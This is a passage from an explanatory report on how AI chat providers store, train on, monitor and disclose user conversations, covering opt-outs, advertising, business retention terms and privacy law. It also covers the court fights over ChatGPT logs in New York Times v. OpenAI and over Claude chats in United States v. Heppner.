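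King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information. This limits their study, because they could compare only what the companies had written, and a company's systems may collect more or less than its policy permits. The omissions are also a problem for users, who have only the policies to rely on when they choose a setting.

Anthropic's offer also didn't let users agree to training but limit storage to 30 days. If they agreed, a chat from October 2025 could stay in Anthropic's training data until October 2030. Anthropic now describes the long-lived copy as "de-identified", meaning that it has removed the link to the user. The text itself could still identify someone, for example by describing an unusual job in a small town. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

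In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would keep chats for up to 30 days if the user refused training. By mid-2026, it had removed that sentence from its help page, which gives 30 days as the time it takes to erase a chat after the user deletes it. Users can return to much older chats, so Anthropic seems to keep a saved chat until the user deletes it, whatever they chose about training.

### What an opt-out doesn't cover

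If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* already listed both periods in 2024, before the 2025 change.

Anthropic can also use flagged chats to train the models its safety team relies on, even if the user has opted out. Since most flags are false alarms, many of these chats are probably harmless. Anthropic can keep scores for seven years, so for up to five years after the text is gone, it may still hold a score suggesting that someone broke the rules, and nobody can check that score against the conversation.

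Feedback is another exception. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years (ten in 2024), unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it. OpenAI has a similar rule. So someone who has opted out of training but clicks thumbs down on one bad answer about a medical problem may give the company everything else they wrote in that chat.

### Changes in 2026

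Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists several additions that took effect on July 8, 2026. Under the most sensitive one, Anthropic may ask some users to verify their age or identity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Depending on the method, it may collect a government ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the person's face. A company with this information and a person's chats knows much more about them than one with only their email address.

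The new policy also has broader wording on disclosure. According to ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of companies' terms, the old policy already let Anthropic disclose data to protect someone's health or safety. The new one mentions law enforcement and covers serious harm to property as well as people. Anthropic needs only a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, so it can volunteer information much as OpenAI does.

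Anthropic said it was still committed to not selling users' data, keeping Claude free of ads, and letting users control whether it trains on their chats.

### The settings in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's help pages describe similar terms for personal accounts in 2026, apart from advertising.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Kept until the user deletes them | Apparently the same, plus de-identified copies for up to 5 years if training is on |
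| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Human review | For abuse or security, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, improving models | Flagged chats may go to safety review |
| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans | None |
| Temporary chats | No training; copy kept for up to 30 days | No training; copy kept for 30 days |
| Deletion | Gone from the account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone from the history immediately and from storage within 30 days, with exceptions |

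The exceptions to deletion include legal duties, such as the court order in the *New York Times* lawsuit.

OpenAI promises that turning off ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", keeps new conversations out of training, but it doesn't promise the same for earlier ones. Anthropic's opt-out excludes earlier chats as well as new ones from future training. With both products, turning off training leaves the chat history in place.

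According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose whether a temporary chat draws on ChatGPT's existing memories of them. Even if they choose not to allow this, OpenAI may use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes. If they save a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, which OpenAI can train on if their training setting allows it.

According to EFF, Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, a tenth of the maximum at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Google deleted ordinary chats after 18 months by default, except for copies its reviewers had read.

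Meta has gone furthest in using chats for advertising. In October 2025, it announced that starting December 16 it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts people see on its platforms in most countries. It said it would exclude sensitive topics such as health and religion.

### How ChatGPT chooses ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. It chooses them using the subject of the current chat and basic information such as the user's general location, so someone asking about mattresses may see a mattress ad below the reply. With personalization on, it can also use past chats, memories and the ads the person has clicked or hidden. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalized ads begin.

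Turning personalization off doesn't stop OpenAI from using the current conversation to pick an ad. Free users can remove ads by accepting lower message limits and fewer features, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. They can also avoid ads by paying for Plus or using temporary chats.

OpenAI says advertisers never see conversations, only totals such as views and clicks. It also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, but even this protection requires software to analyze what people write in order to detect those subjects.

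Under its US privacy policy of April 30, 2026, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners, PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reported. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise to keep chats away from advertisers, but someone who reads only that promise could easily think the company shares nothing.

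### Zero data retention for businesses

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' content by default, and some of these customers can also arrange for zero data retention. Under Anthropic's version, the company doesn't store prompts or Claude's replies after returning the answer. Customers have to request this through the sales team.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists many exceptions to the arrangement, which doesn't cover personal accounts or the ordinary chat apps that Anthropic sells to businesses. Some features can't work without storage. For example, Anthropic keeps data for 29 days when a developer submits a large batch of requests to run later. It can keep data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire.

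A developer can also lose the protection of zero data retention by accident. If a request uses a feature it doesn't cover, the request still goes through and Anthropic stores the data under that feature's usual rules, so the developer has to know which features to avoid. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for organizations that handle medical records, its software rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature.

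Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and anything the law requires. The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos also normally overrides the arrangement. For business customers affected by that rule, Anthropic says its employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see them for reasons such as a safety flag, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an access log that the reviewers can't alter, with an entry for each access. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, but the promise is much more specific than those in the consumer help pages.

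The monitoring system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026 sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who don't want to store the records themselves can have OpenAI store them, encrypted with keys the customers control.

These terms protect the employer, whose interests may differ from the employee's. OpenAI lets eligible Enterprise customers retrieve temporary chats for 30 days. Anthropic's compliance system stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' own machines for six years by default, unless the organization sets another period or has zero data retention for those sessions. If an employee uses a temporary chat at work to ask about a health problem, the chat may be absent from their own history but still available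 to their employer.

### Applying privacy law to a chat log

People in the European Union have legal rights over their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Californians have similar rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both laws let people ask a company for a copy of their data, ask it to delete the data, and get some of it in a form they can take to another service. A company normally has one month to respond under the GDPR and 45 days in California, and can extend either deadline.

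The user's own messages are the easiest case. They usually contain personal data, and the user supplied them, so all three rights should normally apply.

Users can ask for a copy of chatbot replies that are about them, such as one that discusses their divorce. But the EU right to move data to another service covers only what the person "provided", so it may not cover replies, which the company's model wrote. In practice this matters little if the company's export includes both sides of the conversation.

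The laws help users least with safety scores. A score attached to someone's account is probably personal data under both laws, so the person can ask to see it, though the company may object that this would reveal how its safeguards work. Getting the score deleted is harder. California's right of deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, but the company produced the score itself. Under the GDPR, the company can argue that it has an overriding reason to keep the score, such as preventing abuse.

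Chats also contain information about other people. If someone describes a friend's illness to ChatGPT, the friend has privacy rights too, but probably doesn't know the chat exists. To find it, OpenAI would have to search other users' conversations for the friend's name, which would invade those users' privacy. When an employer provides the chatbot, employees generally have to send requests about their data to the employer, because the AI company handles the data on the employer's behalf.

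OpenAI received 1,633,986 requests for access in 2024 and denied 534, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide. It also received 751,976 requests for deletion and completed 739,248 of them, or 98%. These figures count a request as completed even if OpenAI fulfilled only part of it. Most of the requests were presumably simple enough for software to handle, such as exporting a chat history, so the figures are weak evidence of how OpenAI responds when someone asks for a safety score.

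### What an export includes

ChatGPT users can request an export from the settings page or OpenAI's privacy portal. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and if it was requested in settings, the download link expires after 24 hours. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with the person's chat history, other account data and a page for searching the conversations in a browser. The conversations are in JSON, which other programs can read, so a user could move them to another service or keep them as a private archive.

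An export can't bring back deleted chats, even during the 30 days when OpenAI may still have them. OpenAI's description of the export also doesn't mention classifier scores, reviewers' notes or the safety copies of temporary chats. Someone who wants those would need to ask for them specifically, and might not get them.

Business, Enterprise and Healthcare accounts have no self-service export, so their users have to ask the workspace owner for an export. People who merge a personal account into one of these workspaces should export their chats first, since they may be unable to afterwards.

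### What training makes permanent

Deleting a chat or opting out affects only future training. Anthropic states that a user's data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models it has already trained.

Removing a conversation from a trained model is hard because of how training works. Software makes many small changes to the model's parameters, each based on a batch of text and on the parameters left by earlier changes. Removing one conversation would therefore mean working out how every later change would have gone without it. The reliable way to do that is to retrain the model from a point before it saw the conversation, which is far too expensive to do for individual requests. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

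One person's chat usually has very little effect on a model. The main risk is that the model memorizes an unusual passage and repeats it to someone else, which EFF says could happen in certain cases. Companies try to prevent this by filtering out personal details before training, and they can block some outputs afterward.

Since 2025, California's privacy law has recognized that an AI system capable of outputting personal information can contain it. The EDPB similarly said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A right to deletion may therefore extend to the model itself, but it is unclear what a company would have to do if it can't find the data among a trillion parameters.

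The timing of an opt-out therefore matters. A user who turns off training in December can keep their October chats out of Anthropic's next model only if the company hasn't started training it, and users usually can't find out whether it has.

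## New York Times v. OpenAI: deleted chats kept and 20 million logs disclosed

A court can order a company to keep chats that its users have deleted. OpenAI had to do this for four and a half months in 2025 because news publishers were suing it over copyright. It later had to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations from users who had no part in the lawsuit.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, saying they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI systems. The *Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and others have joined the litigation (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In federal court in Manhattan, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides disputes about evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein can set aside her decisions if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

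### Why the publishers wanted conversations

The publishers object both to OpenAI training its models on their articles and to ChatGPT reproducing them. ChatGPT can reproduce an article that the model memorized in training or that it looked up online while answering. The logs can show how often each happens with real users.

The logs also bear on OpenAI's main defense, fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A court considers, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A log in which ChatGPT answers a question about the news in its own words could help OpenAI, or it could help the publishers by showing that readers no longer need to visit their sites.

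In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If the court takes that view, the logs could matter more than the training data.

In May 2024, the publishers first asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search for them. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations, which leaves only details such as the date searchable. To find every chat that mentions the *Times*, it would have to decompress billions of them.

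### The order to keep deleted chats

In American courts, a company facing a lawsuit must stop its routine deletion of relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the judge can take steps to repair the harm. If the company meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company. The publishers reminded OpenAI of this duty in January 2024. They say it took them 11 months to learn that OpenAI was still deleting chats, according to the Ars Technica article *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

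In January 2025 they asked Wang to step in. She refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted to delete, or anonymize them. She imagined a user who gets around the *Times*' paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence.

In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. She ruled this way because OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep the chats voluntarily, and new figures from the publishers suggested it was deleting a significant number of them.

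OpenAI asked her to reconsider. It argued that the deleted chats added nothing to the tens of billions it still had, and that keeping them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Wang (2025) refused in a second *Order* on May 16. She pointed out that OpenAI was assuming the deleted chats were no different from the rest, and that it hadn't addressed her paywall example.

A simple formula shows how much that assumption matters. Let *d* be the share of chats that OpenAI deletes, and *k* how many times likelier a deleted chat is to contain a copied article than a surviving one. Then:

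true rate of copying ÷ rate among surviving chats = (1 − d) + d × k

If the rate was the same among deleted and surviving chats (*k* = 1), the surviving chats give an accurate picture. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after the *Times* sued. If they are right, and the rate was five times as high among the deleted chats (*k* = 5), the overall rate would be about 2.3 times the rate among surviving chats.

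Nobody knew *k*, but OpenAI suggested estimating it by sampling both groups and comparing how often each contained the publishers' material. Wang agreed at the May 27 hearing. According to a later order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, she also said there that she was "absolutely not" interested in giving the publishers the chats OpenAI was keeping under her order. The public version of the publishers' 2026 sanctions brief blacks out the results of the comparison.

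OpenAI objected to Stein in June, and its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it disregarded users' privacy decisions. Stein rejected the objection on June 26, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is probably true of some users, but most presumably delete chats for other reasons. The order made sense as a stopgap until someone had tested the inference, but keeping it in force into the fall is harder to defend.

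OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats ended by agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025), which Wang signed in October, let OpenAI return to normal deletion from September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Most of the domains appear to be news sites, so the publishers may have been looking for sites that use ChatGPT to rewrite other people's articles.

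### Who was covered and who could object

In June 2025, OpenAI told customers that the preservation order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and to developers without zero data retention. The 20 million conversations came from a smaller group that excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and developer traffic, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*.

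| Type of account | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats in mid-2025? | Could its chats be among the 20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Team (since renamed Business) | Yes | No |
| Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| Developers, ordinary terms | Yes | No |
| Developers with zero data retention | No | No |

OpenAI couldn't hand over logs it never made, so zero data retention protected customers better than a promise to delete chats after 30 days.

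ChatGPT's users were not parties to the case and had no automatic right to be heard. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked on May 16 to intervene only to oppose the preservation order, Law360 reported. Wang denied the request because a company needs a lawyer to appear in federal court, according to a June 2025 report by Ars Technica. She also rejected a request from another user, Aidan Hunt, who feared a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang replied that an order requiring a private company to retain data for a lawsuit was not such a program.

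That left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy. It did so at length, but it also had an interest in keeping damaging conversations from the publishers.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked Wang for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but by August they had accepted 20 million for the time being. They picked the conversations from a list that gave only metadata, and OpenAI began to retrieve, decompress and de-identify them.

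The publishers expected the agreement to give them the entire sample, but OpenAI said it had only ever meant to search the sample and hand over the conversations that concerned the publishers' work.

On November 7, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, which restricts who can see evidence in the case. Wang also cited a California lawsuit in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge in that case never had to consider users' privacy.

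Wang refused to reconsider on December 2 because OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She also wondered why OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million conversations if it never planned to hand them over, and suggested it might have been a tactic. This seems a little unfair, since a careful company would want to remove personal details before letting anyone search the chats, whatever it planned to disclose.

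OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) notes that Wang soon ordered the company to give the same logs to a group of authors who were suing it. On December 10, she refused to pause her orders while Stein considered OpenAI's objections, so OpenAI had to start handing over conversations before he ruled. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

### OpenAI's objections and the judges' answers

OpenAI's main objection was that almost none of the conversations were relevant to the case. The publishers' own estimate was that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats related to their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

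The publishers later claimed that 14% to 24% of the logs were relevant, or roughly 3 to 5 million logs in the sample. They relied on a study that had classified that share of ChatGPT conversations as "Seeking Information". In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) replied that this category would include a question about how to poach an egg.

The publishers' second estimate is surely too high, but their first leaves out chats that matter for fair use. Stein accepted Wang's view that logs without any copied text could help OpenAI with that defense, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If OpenAI can use such chats to argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace newspapers, the publishers should be able to check them. It is less clear why they needed the text of every conversation. They could calculate how often copying occurs from the number of copies and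 the size of the sample, and they could study whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper by reading conversations about the news, without seeing someone's questions about eggs or their marriage.

OpenAI therefore proposed to search the sample for relevant conversations. It cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which a judge in the same district had ordered a keyword search of customers' chats with an automated weight-loss coach rather than the disclosure of 2,500 people's chats. The publishers objected that their choice of search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI pointed out that lawyers routinely negotiate search terms and had already done so in this case.

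A better argument against keyword searches is that they miss some copying. ChatGPT can repeat several paragraphs of an article without naming the newspaper, or paraphrase it so thoroughly that no distinctive phrase remains. Software that compared each chat with the publishers' articles would catch more of the copying, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to run it properly. Stein didn't have to decide which method was best, because he found that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome one.

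On privacy, OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The appeals court had ruled that a judge went too far by ordering disclosure of the calls without limiting it to relevant ones, and that a protective order didn't fix this. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them legally, whereas the callers in *Rajaratnam* hadn't known anyone was recording them.

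The distinction is real, but "voluntarily" overstates how much choice users had. People can't use ChatGPT without sending OpenAI their text, and few would have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also found Wang had protected users through three measures: a sample limited to 20 million logs, de-identification, and the protective order. Limiting the sample protects only the users it leaves out, so the privacy of those still in it depends on the other two measures.

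### What de-identification can't remove

On its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says its de-identification process is "intended to remove or mask" personally identifiable and other private information. Software can usually find names, email addresses and phone numbers because they have recognizable forms. It is much worse at detecting when several ordinary facts together identify someone.

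If a chat mentions a town of 10,000 people and an illness that affects one person in 500, about 20 people fit. If the writer also mentions being a retired teacher with twin sons, probably only one person fits, and a neighbor could name that person. Removing the town's name would help, but the chat may also mention a local festival or a closed factory that reveals it. A tool that removed every such clue would have to delete much of the conversation.

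OpenAI's filing cites a well-known case from 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymized users and two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article critical of Wang's decision, cites a newer case in which researchers found full names, addresses and ID numbers in a set of 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations. A good filter would catch most of those, but the conversations averaged 43,000 words each, which leaves plenty of other clues to a user's identity.

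The risk to users in this lawsuit is smaller than it was with AOL, which put its data on the open internet. Here the readers are lawyers and experts under a court order, who have little reason to track down the people in the chats. OpenAI says its access controls also prevent them from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. But a stranger may still be reading about someone's divorce or debts, and removing the person's name doesn't fully solve that.

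### What became of the logs

OpenAI handed over the sample on December 15, 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, according to the publishers' sanctions brief (News Plaintiffs (2026)). At a January hearing, Wang said this came to over a thousand redactions per conversation, which she called "mind boggling", and that OpenAI had made the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that this version still hid many of their names and web domains.

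Some of this conflict is hard to avoid because reporters' bylines and the names of people in news stories are personal names. A filter that removes all personal names protects users, but it also removes some of the best evidence that ChatGPT copied an article.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The publishers say 78 million of these came from a collection that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified by June 2023 for its own tests. If so, OpenAI had been studying tens of millions of users' conversations long before it told the court that producing 20 million would be difficult and intrusive. Its claim of technical difficulty then looks weaker, but the privacy concern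 remains, since giving chats to an opponent is different from using them inside the company. OpenAI later said the collection had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025.

On July 9, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its logs, and of continuing to delete chats after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI had deleted over a million of the conversations they chose for the sample and replaced them, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Those figures add up to more than 1.7 million, but elsewhere the publishers claim more than two million.

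OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The publishers' brief is one side's argument, and the public version blacks out much of the testimony it relies on. But Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had obeyed her preservation order.

It isn't clear how many of the missing conversations were deleted by users. Deletion may have kept those users' chats out of the sample, as they intended. The missing conversations may also have made the sample less reliable as evidence for the publishers.

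The publishers' experts have analyzed the 20 million conversations. The publishers now want the court to stop OpenAI from using the sample at all, but to let the publishers use it to show how ChatGPT handles their articles. They say it is one of only two sets they have with chats in which ChatGPT looked up pages online. The other arrived in late May 2026, after the normal deadline.

Rijo reported that, as of November 2, 2026, the parties were waiting for a ruling on fair use that could settle much of the case without a trial. OpenAI's list of the year's main filings and rulings doesn't include a decision on the July sanctions request. The October 2025 agreement sets no date for erasing the deleted chats that OpenAI had already set aside. OpenAI may still have chats that American users deleted in June 2025, unless a later order has allowed it to erase them.

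## United States v. Heppner: a user's own chats as evidence

Prosecutors and people in lawsuits usually want the chats of one person rather than those of 20 million strangers. The best-known case involved Bradley Heppner, a Dallas finance executive. In 2025, knowing that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home that November. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a court decided whether they could.

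In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that a user's chats with a public AI service about a pending criminal investigation were not privileged. He believed this was the first American decision on the question.

### Why Heppner lost

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to reject Heppner's claim of privilege. He also found that Heppner couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.

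The purpose of the chats was harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them, but they admitted that they hadn't told him to. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent. The same chats could then have been privileged. Rakoff held that Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by later sharing them with his lawyers. He added that Heppner had waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude.

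Rakoff's point about training seems too broad. He cited Anthropic's policy from February 2025, before the company began training on consumer chats by default. Anthropic's right to disclose chats is a better reason to doubt their confidentiality, although many email providers have similar terms and email to a lawyer can still be privileged.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff held that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents influenced their later strategy but didn't reflect their strategy at the time.

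The FBI took the documents under a search warrant, which Heppner's lawyers didn't challenge, and Anthropic never had to hand over anything. A federal rule lets defendants withhold papers they made for their defense when they share evidence with prosecutors before trial, but Rakoff found that it didn't apply because the FBI had used a warrant to get the documents.

In May 2026 a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and three other charges. The court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

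### Civil courts disagree about work product

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was suing her employer without a lawyer. Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*. People can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing a communication with almost any outsider, but they usually lose work product protection only by giving the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Patti concluded that typing notes into ChatGPT does neither.

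Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, reached a similar result in Colorado. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", so it covers people who have no lawyer. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and he had lawyers but acted on his own. However, she ordered Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer, to name the AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information and barred him from putting more of it into ordinary chatbots.

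In June, a Texas business court extended the protection to a company that did have lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge privately reviewed the withheld ChatGPT conversations. He then ordered the company to hand over the pages that weren't work product and to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

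Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that Rakoff's decision differs from these mostly because the circumstances differed. That explains the cases where people had no lawyer better than it explains the Texas case. Rakoff also openly disagreed with an earlier civil decision that had protected material no lawyer asked for. So the courts do seem to disagree about whether the doctrine protects a client's thinking or only a lawyer's. In civil cases, protecting a client's thinking too fits the text of the rule better.

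Even that view doesn't protect every chat. In October 2026 a federal court in Florida refused to give blanket protection to a defendant's conversations with AI models. He has to show, document by document, that he prepared the material for litigation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). None of these rulings would protect someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness or a failing marriage with no lawsuit in mind.

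### How authorities and opponents get chats

A conversation often exists both on the provider's servers and on the user's device, and the rules for getting each copy differ.

| Route | What it usually requires |
|---|---|
| Search warrant served on the provider | A judge finds probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
| Government subpoena to the provider | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's prior approval; reaches account data rather than messages |
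| Emergency request to the provider | No court order, but the company must believe that someone is in danger of death or serious injury |
| Search of a phone or computer | A warrant or the owner's consent |
| Civil subpoena to the provider | Relevance to a lawsuit; the user can ask a judge to block it |
| Discovery from the user | Relevance to a lawsuit, at a reasonable burden; the user can object |

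Technology companies typically require a warrant for messages and a subpoena for account data, and Microsoft publishes this as its policy. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has similar rules and may reject requests that are too broad or vague.

Police often don't need to ask the company for a user's chats. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a *Washington Post* article, quotes Michael Price, a lawyer at a national association of criminal defense lawyers, who says most people agree when police ask to search their phones, though he thinks they shouldn't. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri whom police suspected of damaging 17 cars, agreed to a search of his phone. On the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT,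 "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.

In civil cases, the user may have to hand over chats directly. A Michigan tire salesman's former employer sued him for taking customers to a rival, and the salesman's lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices to show openness. The search turned up a chat in which he had asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a subpoena. In August 2026, the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees for withholding information.

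People who sue can also expose their own chats. A teenager who sued social media companies over his mental health problems had asked ChatGPT about his father's remarks on a possible settlement. The companies' lawyers put that question and other private conversations into the public record.

A litigant may also seek a user's chats from the provider. In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies that one defendant, John Recchio, had used to write his court filings, and for any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the case. Recchio, who had no lawyer, asked the court to block the subpoena. In *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) blocked it because she found the reasoning in Morgan's case persuasive. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation.

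Recchio could object only because he knew about the subpoena. In its instructions for civil requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users, "where legally possible and appropriate", before it discloses their data. A user who misses the notice, or can't afford a lawyer, may lose the chance to object.

The Stored Communications Act could give users stronger protection. It generally bars the providers it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, who have to ask the user instead. But the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits found that OpenAI hadn't shown the act applies to ChatGPT. If the act doesn't apply, civil subpoenas for chats could become much more common.

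### Does the Constitution protect chats held by a company?

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search someone's phone. The protection is less certain for data people give to a company, because of a rule called the third-party doctrine. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dialed, because they had shared this information with the bank or phone company.

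Later courts limited the third-party doctrine. In *Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can expect privacy in email stored by a provider. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for extended records of a phone's location, even though the phone company holds them. Dominguez Braswell cited both cases when she wrote that people don't give up all privacy by using a third party's system. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to invite personal disclosures.

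Rakoff took nearly the opposite position. He wrote, quoting the January 2026 decision on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, that users don't have substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI company. The two opinions don't settle the Fourth Amendment question, because neither judge was deciding it.

The comparison with email is imperfect because an email provider carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot company receives the message and has its own model answer. The *Warshak* court also suggested that users might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider says it intends to monitor their messages. AI companies say that they scan chats and that staff read some of them. A government lawyer could cite those statements to argue that a warrant isn't necessary.

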